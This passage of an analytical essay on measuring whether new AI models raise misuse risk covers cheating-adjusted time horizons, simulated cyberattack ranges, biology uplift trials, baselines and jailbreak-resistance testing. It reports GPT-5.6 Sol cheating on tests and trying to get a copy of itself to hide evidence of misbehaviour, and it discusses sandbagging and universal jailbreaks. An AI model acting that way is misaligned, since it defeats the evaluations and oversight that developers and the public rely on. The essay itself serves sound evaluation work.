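| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
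| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos under the usual scoring rule, but far ahead of Opus 4.6 if cheating counts as success.

METR's usual rule seems right for measuring whether a model can do the work, since stealing an answer does not show that it can. But the rule probably gives too low a figure, because a model that took the shortcut might have managed the task honestly. Breaking out of a test's rules is also a skill that a hacker could use. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and no single one should be compared with another model's score.

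### Ten runs of a simulated attack

A model can succeed on one run and fail on the next under identical conditions. This variation matters when interpreting results from The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model finished 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10.

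It would be easy to write that the success rate had doubled. Fisher's exact test shows how weak the evidence for that is. There were 9 finished runs among the 20. If both versions were equally good, the 9 finishes would fall among the 20 runs at random, and the chance that exactly *k* of them belong to the earlier version is

*P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For *k* = 3 this gives 120 × 210 / 167,960, or 0.150. Adding the more lopsided splits (2, 1 or 0 finishes for the earlier version) brings it to 0.185. Splits that favour the earlier version by as much are equally likely, so the total is about 0.37.

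Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in 37% of such comparisons. By convention, researchers want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5%, which would have required the newer version to finish 9 of its 10 runs. The 95% confidence intervals, 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 of 10, overlap heavily. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

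However, a high p-value does not show the versions are equal. The newer version also finished AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version never did. It is reasonable to believe the model improved between the two tests, but not to estimate by how much.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and finished none of them, while the earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three runs. The difference in finished runs is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Step counts provide more information because they give more credit to a run that fails at step 25 than to one that fails at step 5.

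Even so, the six-step gap is not conclusive. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in three runs of 32, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly above Opus 4.6. Results this spread out imply a standard deviation of about seven steps or more, and with ten runs per model, a six-step gap is near the limit of what chance could produce. The newer version's results remove most of the doubt. It finished 6 runs and Opus 4.6 finished none, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01.

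AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, with stronger security and no route planted by the designers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This result hardly needs a statistical test, since even two failures by Sol would give a p-value of about 0.01 against 12 successes out of 12.

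AISI lists many limits to this test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions that no human defended the network, that AISI had to turn off one of the Windows protections, and that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems too easily. These limits make the test a poor guide to attacks on real companies. But Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed, so they can't explain the difference between the models.

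### When a test is too easy

Zero Energy cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, because both solved it every time. When a test is saturated like this, equal scores are not evidence of equal ability. Time and cost can still distinguish the models for a while. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Other tests are also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises on every attempt, even with the low token limit. METR's progress report for February (2026) describes its newly enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Such results only show a model's minimum capability. AISI called its findings on the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

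Testers can then compare the model with the trend. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the revised trend. When METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol, it concluded from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That may well be right, but judging a model by the trend assumes that it hasn't jumped ahead, which is what the test was meant to determine.

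A departure from the trend needs an explanation too. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved faster than its earlier models. It attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI speeding up research, so it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Expert judgement can cover some of what a score leaves out, such as whether a model can recover from an unfamiliar problem. Experts' forecasts are less dependable. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but a model solved it the first time AISI used the test.

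Anthropic also surveyed its staff about Mythos Preview and collected examples of work in which the model fell short of the company's researchers. Staff who use a model every day on real problems have evidence that short tests don't provide. But they also know which model is new and work for the company that sells it, which may bias their answers. A survey would be more convincing if staff rated the old and new models on similar work without knowing which was which.

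### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model might instead underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for example because it has learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. Its scores would then understate its capability. If the newer model sandbagged and the older one did not, a real gain could look like no change or even a decline.

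Recognising a test can lower a model's score, but it can also lead the model to try harder or look for weaknesses in the marking, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it tried to expose hidden tests. On tests of propensity, a model that recognises the test is likely to look better behaved than it would be in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

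METR found it somewhat reassuring that so much of the model's bad behaviour was visible. It would worry more if a later model showed much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether this has happened, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Anthropic separately checked whether Mythos Preview was sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities. It also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, and tried suppressing those signals. These checks can catch some concealment. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence because it can omit that the model recognised a test.

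### Precautionary designations are not measurements

Saturated tests and uncertain elicitation make it harder to rule out that a model has passed a threshold. In three prominent cases, the developer took the precaution of classifying the model as having passed one.

Anthropic had ruled out the need for AI Safety Level 3 protections for its earlier models. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, so it released that model with them in May 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave similar reasons in February 2026 for treating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity.

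There is a good argument for acting this way. If *P* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and *C* what the safeguards cost the company and its legitimate users, precaution makes sense whenever

*P × L > C*

If, for illustration, the model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, and safeguards costing 4 would then prevent a loss of 100, they save 10 on average and are worth having even though the model is probably below the threshold. Waiting for proof would also give people time to misuse the model. The argument is stronger still because test results are minimum figures, which better elicitation can only raise later.

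A model can receive a higher risk rating than its predecessor without being more capable. The developer might make a precautionary designation because its tests have become saturated, because it has found a better way to elicit abilities, or because it now considers the possible harm greater. The date of a designation also doesn't show when the ability appeared, since an earlier model may already have had it or a later one may be the first to have it. Two models with the same precautionary rating can also differ greatly in capability.

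The designation should therefore be recorded as "not ruled out". Evidence that capability rose has to come from somewhere else, preferably from running the new model and its predecessor on the same test with the same budget. Readers can also look in the system card for the result that would have let the developer rule the danger out. If the developer doesn't name one, outsiders can't tell what evidence would make it lift the designation.

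## Judging whether more capability means more risk

A model can score much higher on a test of dangerous knowledge without making an attack more likely, because the attacker may lack something else, such as laboratory skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner has a 40% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying out a sound plan in the laboratory. He succeeds in 0.4% of attempts. A model that ensures the plan is sound raises this to 1%. The next model may score far higher on planning, but better planning can't raise the figure further.

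Testing a model alone also doesn't show how well a person can use its answers. The Virology Capabilities Test contains 322 difficult troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it and recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own, but novices working with a model scored 28%. Some of that gap exists because the novices used older models. The rest is presumably because they asked poor questions or didn't recognise good answers.

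Uplift trials give more direct evidence of potential harm. Researchers give one group a model and a similar group the tools they would otherwise use, then compare how well the two groups do.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. The people assessing the results did not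 know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came fairly close to measuring capability risk.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference is well within chance (p = 0.759). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a higher share of that group reached the step.

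Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore do anything from reducing that chance by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The work was much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is some evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some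 confidence" even in ruling out a very large effect.

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A prediction of the novices' success based on that score would have been far too high.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

Better models may not help novices much if they failed for lack of manual skill, but could help a good deal more if the models had given them bad advice. One of the researchers described bad advice, telling Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the manual skill explanation, since a video can show a movement that text describes badly.

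Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, a step that needed only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with access to models who requested materials had chosen correctly, yet only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the difficulty was at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

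The higher figure may be an overestimate, because people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. The group without AI completed this task at least as often as the group with AI. Bad advice can explain why the models didn't help, but not why so many novices in both groups failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so repeating the trial with them could show more uplift. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models yet. The estimate of 1.4 describes mid-2025 models, and using it to reassure people about late-2026 models would be a mistake.

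### Trials that end with a plan

Developers can't wait for an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, so they mostly test whether a model improves people's written work. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. They had 16 hours. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

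| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

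People using Opus 4.5 made fewer critical mistakes than people using the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic warns that trial conditions may explain some of the differences. If an extra day can matter about as much as a new model, a gap of 2.3 failures between two small groups is only moderate evidence of a gain in capability.

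In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. All ten participants had the model, so the graders had to estimate how much it had contributed. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

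These protocol trials and the laboratory trial measure different steps between a model's ability and real harm. A protocol trial can test a new model before its release and shows whether people plan better with it. It can't show whether they could carry out the plan, and Anthropic stresses that a large gap remains between even a perfect protocol and actual harm. A laboratory trial covers more of that gap, but Hong and colleagues still supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Newer models had also replaced the ones they tested by the time they published.

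*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) compared novices with and without models on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Scale Labs, which ran the study with partners, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

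Most other trials have been very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, and a trial by Anthropic with 30 experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model released in November, also describes a small uplift trial, in which ten people used that model and ten used a rival's open model, Kimi K3. The mean scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both medians were zero, and a few people accounted for nearly all of the difference between the means.

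Who takes part in a trial also matters. The review argues that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Several of Anthropic's experts thought instead that the model helps most where the user knows least, though one cautioned that people may miss errors outside their own field. The laboratory trial gives that caution some support, because participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A trial with novices therefore can't settle how much a model helps a trained team.

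### From uplift to a change in risk

Even a reliable uplift figure does not directly measure risk. The misuse formula uses the rise in the chance of success, measured in percentage points. Multiplying a chance of success by 1.4 adds four points if it starts at 10%, but almost nothing if it starts at 0.01%. Small gains can also compound over a long project. If each of three independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated that completing all three core tasks became only 1.3 times as likely, so their data show no sign of compounding, but the data are too sparse to rule it out.

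Forecasters expect risk to rise more slowly than uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This could follow if a quarter of the present risk comes from people whom the uplift would affect. Making that quarter five times as large and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, or twice the present risk. The forecast is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows why a fivefold uplift should not be reported as a fivefold increase in risk.

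Murray and colleagues propose a more systematic method, which uses measurable indicators, such as test scores and uplift results, to estimate the separate terms of a risk model. They require the tasks in a test to be demonstrably relevant to the term being estimated. Converting a score into a probability is the difficult part, and it requires expert judgement. In one ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, human experts estimated increases in total risk that could be more than ten times those estimated by language models playing the part of experts. The experts may well be right that risk rises, but the estimates depend too heavily on who makes them to show by how much.

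In hacking, there are fewer steps between a high test score and real harm, because a model can do much of the work itself and nobody needs manual skill. But the tests usually leave out defenders. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no human defenders, so a rise from no finished runs to twelve out of twelve is good evidence that risk has gone up for weakly defended targets, but more of a warning for well-defended ones.

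### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk, like uplift, depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. It also notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

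The choice can change the answer. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same attack, and each has a 6% chance of success with a new model. All numbers in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Best tools of 2023 | 1% | 50 |
| Developer's previous model | 4% | 20 |
| Best open model available today | 5.5% | 5 |
| Advice from a human specialist | 10% | −40 |

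Two companies could correctly report that the same model adds 50 successes and that it adds 5, if they compared it with different baselines. Few attackers can hire a specialist, so a model that does worse than one may still be the best help available to the rest. A negative number in a comparison with a specialist therefore doesn't mean the model is safe.

A fixed-date baseline suits a capability threshold, as in OpenAI's rules for biology. Anthropic measured uplift for Mythos Preview against the tools of 2023, which its internet-only group roughly represents. This uplift includes all AI progress since then, so it can be large even if the new model adds little beyond its predecessor. The previous model is the right baseline for deciding whether a developer's latest model is more dangerous than the last. Judging what a release would change requires knowing what attackers could use instead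 today.

That last comparison can hide risk that accumulates across developers. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the chance of success by half a percentage point over the best one available, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet together they have added five points. Williams and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation, which becomes more serious where a safety framework lets a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. They add that developers rarely know a rival's true capabilities or safeguards, and that two models with different strengths might do more harm together than either could alone. A claim of low marginal risk is therefore worth little unless the developer names the other model and shows results for both on the same tasks.

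### How long the difference lasts

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter most for today's baseline because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A closed model's advantage lasts until an open model catches up, and observers usually give this lag in months.

A lag in months is a poor measure of danger unless it is converted into a difference in ability. If the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, a hypothetical open model four months behind the leaders could complete tasks about 55% as long (1 / 2^(4/4.7)), and one eight months behind could complete tasks about 31% as long. A lag measured on general tests also may not apply to a particular danger, because an open model could be nearly level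 with the leaders in programming but well behind in biology.

Not every attacker can use the best open model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The baseline may therefore be last month's open release for a well-funded group, but a much weaker model for someone with a laptop.

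Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this difference. If a developer withholds a model, each group looks for a substitute through theft, a rival's release or its own development. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate λ per year, so that its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model would then give that group

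*expected gain in capability = q × e^(−λt)*

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, a release would add 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers (e^(−0.95)) and 50% for the defenders (e^(−0.70)). In this case withholding has delayed the defenders more.

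Release still isn't necessarily the better choice, because opportunistic attackers, who would never look for a substitute, gain almost the full benefit from it. Commey also counts the inability to recall a published model as a drawback, and finds that each of the four release policies he compares is best under some assumptions. The rates in his model are also assumed, but the model does show that the claim "withholding buys time" is incomplete without specifying which attackers are delayed.

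A developer can also give defenders the model first and release it later. This provides a real head start only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the exclusive period lasts τ years, Commey's assumptions give

*chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

where λ is the attackers' rate. With his rate of 0.95 and an exclusive period of six months, defenders who take six months on average (μ = 2) have about a 52% chance. Defenders who take two months (μ = 6) have about 84%. The speed of patching can matter as much as the length of the delay, and the developer controls only part of it.

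### Changes outside the model

Tse and colleagues estimate risk from four factors: where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Of these, only capability is a property of the model, so the other three can change while every test score stays the same.

Patched software is the simplest case of risk falling while a model's capability stays the same. If a model can exploit 100 flaws and software companies fix 80 of them, it can do less damage, provided that users install the fixes. A test that still runs the old software will give the same score as before. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws, but a count of flaws found doesn't show how many computers now have the fixes. New defences such as better monitoring can also make an attack fail even when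 the model does its part well.

The risk rises if more people want to attack or if the same attackers can afford more attempts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have equal success rates, but at the median cost of a run in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy simulation, $10,000 would pay for 23 runs with GPT-6 Astra and 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each run had an independent 2% chance of breaking into some real target (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would rise from 37% to 70%.

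These changes affect capability risk without making the model more or less capable. A developer that loosens its restrictions because the main flaws have been patched may be responding to a real fall in risk, and it should be able to name the flaws and say how many users have installed the fixes.

### What recorded misuse can prove

Reports of criminals using AI seem like the most direct evidence of all. But the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

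*recorded cases = users × misuse per user × share detected*

Suppose that a model has a million users, 20 of them misuse it, and the developer detects 10% of cases, so it records two. A year later the model has three million users, misuse per user is the same, and better monitoring catches 30% of cases. There are now 60 cases and the developer records 18, nine times as many as before. This increase can be explained without any increase in the model's capability, because the number of users and the detection rate each tripled.

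Recorded cases also don't show what would have happened without the model. A criminal who wrote a phishing email with one model might have used another, or written it himself. Murray and colleagues include incident reports among their evidence but warn that such evidence applies to a specific model and soon goes out of date.

A single well-investigated incident can prove that a model is able to help with a serious attack outside a test, which many minor reports can't. For example, investigators might have the chat logs and be able to show that a person without technical skills broke into a defended network with the model's help. The evidence would be more convincing if the same person had tried and failed with older tools. A single case would not show how often this happens.

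An absence of incidents is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Developers can't see what users do with an open model on their own computers, and successful attackers have good reason to hide their methods. The record is also too short to rule out rare disasters. If attacks of a certain kind happened independently at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without an attack therefore can't exclude a rate just below one a year, which would be intolerable for a biological catastrophe.

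Trends are more useful when the developer reports cases per user, keeps its detection method the same and separates attempts from successes. A rise in successful attacks by people with little skill, with no similar rise among users of older models, would be fairly good evidence that capability risk has increased.

### How much each finding counts

The table assumes that testers compared the models under equal conditions. "Fixed date" and "today's tools" refer to the baseline.

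| Finding | What it suggests about capability risk | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| In a large randomised trial, more people complete a realistic harmful task (or a safe stand-in) with the new model than with the old one | Risen | Strong for that task and that kind of user |
| Investigators show that an unskilled person did serious damage that earlier tools had not made possible | Risen | Strong that the ability exists, weak on how common it is |
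| The new model completes whole simulated attacks that the old one never finishes | Risen | Strong for weakly defended targets, moderate for others |
| People write better plans with the new model | Risen | Moderate, weak if the groups are small |
| The model scores higher on a knowledge test | Perhaps risen | Weak alone |
| The same attack becomes much cheaper to attempt | Risen | Moderate, strong if cost was what held attackers back |
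| An equally capable open model appears | Fallen against today's tools, unchanged against a fixed date | Strong for attackers who can run it |
| Users install fixes for the flaws the model could exploit | Fallen | Strong for those flaws, weak for new ones |
| The new model does worse on dangerous tasks despite a full effort to elicit its abilities | Fallen | Moderate, because it may be underperforming on purpose |
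| A trial finds no significant difference | Perhaps unchanged | Weak, unless the interval rules out any rise large enough to matter |
| Old and new models perform equally on a range of realistic tasks that neither finds too easy | Unchanged | Moderate to strong, depending on the range |
| Recorded misuse goes up or down | Unclear | Weak without figures for users and detection |
| The developer makes a precautionary designation | Not ruled out that it has risen | Weak |
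| The developer widens or narrows access | Nothing | None |

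## Testing the safeguards separately from the model

Loosening a classifier or admitting new customers doesn't change a model's abilities, but it can greatly change the residual risk. Developers may patch a bypass, loosen safeguards after complaints about refusals, or add monitoring after an incident, as OpenAI did after July 2026. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

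Testers can measure what safeguards contribute by running the same harmful tasks on the helpful-only model and on the released version, whose safeguards they try to bypass. Suppose the helpful-only model completes 60 of 100 tasks and the released version completes 6. If a classifier update cuts the released version's result to 2 and the helpful-only model still completes 60, the release has become safer but the model's capability has not changed. If a successor completes 80 tasks without safeguards and 6 with them, capability has risen and the safeguards have offset the increase.

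According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A gap between their hacking scores therefore reflects their different safeguards. But when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a score for Fable 5 may partly measure Opus 4.8.

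### Two kinds of error

Testing a safeguard requires measuring both the share of harmful requests it blocks and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake, because a safeguard that refused everything would stop every harmful request but make the model useless. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of just over 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart and reports separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals. If a developer publishes only a fall in risky answers, the model may be refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

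In February 2025, Anthropic published jailbreak success rates with and without an early version of its classifiers. Kumari's *Explained* reports that in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 would still have worked. That is a drop of 81.6 percentage points, or 95% of the original rate, though TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* calls it an 81.6% reduction. The same article reports that the classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Anthropic also admitted to "impractically high refusal rates" during its tests.

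The test prompts also have to resemble what an attacker would send. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, compared the safety ratings of 39 models with their scores under attack, and every model scored worse under attack.

Even a realistic block rate can mislead, because attackers try again. If a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests, that doesn't mean only 5% of attackers get help. If each try is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). If the developer closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance drops to 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures, and they can also open new accounts.

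### How hard testers had to work

The effort skilled testers need to find a bypass is a better guide to how well safeguards withstand persistent attackers. Testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to comply with a whole class of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed rose from minutes to several hours, but that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The increase is a big improvement, though several hours of work won't deter a skilled and determined group.

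The AI Security Institute doesn't seem to have published a second trends report since then, and the newer evidence is patchy. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour are a less dependable measure once software can do part of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's testers had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The similarity to December's "several hours" doesn't show that safeguards are unchanged, because the models differ and the requests may too.

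How long safeguards hold depends heavily on the kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (specialists who simulate attacks), the same model withstood attempts at biological misuse for about five hours and attempts in other harmful categories for about ten minutes. The talk attributes progress in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically have better safeguards, and a developer that has protected a model well against biological misuse may have done little about fraud.

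FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, estimates how much it costs to find an attack that gets past a model's safeguards. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal attack at roughly $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimated cost for each is above $14,200.

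The tester's skill mattered a lot. On Grok, 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided ones produced 385. A failed search also doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of such random attacks worked on a model, 1,000 tries would still have a 5% chance of finding none, and attackers aren't limited to FAR.AI's collection. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did elicit help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer tests may also find more. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the start-up Gray Swan in which safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

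None of these figures covers harm that a model does on its own initiative. To test safeguards against such harm, testers have to attack the monitoring meant to catch the model, and the AI Security Institute has begun doing this with AI companies' internal monitors.

### Vetting and stolen weights

A developer can keep a model with weak safeguards fairly safe by choosing its customers carefully. The level of safety depends on how the developer checks identities, what it lets each customer do, and whether it would notice a customer's employee sharing the account. The number of approved organisations doesn't show any of this. The best evidence would be an outside test in which people with false credentials applied for access.

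Vetting seems less developed than classifiers. Anthropic says it expects to block Fable 5 users from penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and similar work until it can better limit access to known good actors. In June 2026 it also had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, need their own protection because a thief can run a stolen model without classifiers or monitoring. As an invented example, suppose 1% of attackers get past a product's safeguards, and there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights and shares them with every attacker. The expected share of attackers who get help from the model is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 3%, and theft accounts for two thirds of it. Even a perfect classifier would not reduce the risk from theft, so a report on safeguards is incomplete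 if it leaves out security.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect estimates the probability *p* that a request is harmful, and the developer decides how high *p* must be before the system blocks the request. If wrongly blocking a harmless request costs *c* and answering a harmful one costs *L*, blocking is worthwhile when

*p × L > (1 − p) × c*, which is the same as *p > c / (c + L)*

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a stronger model raises that ratio to 999, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. It can therefore make sense to block requests that are almost certainly harmless, and to block more of them as models become more dangerous.

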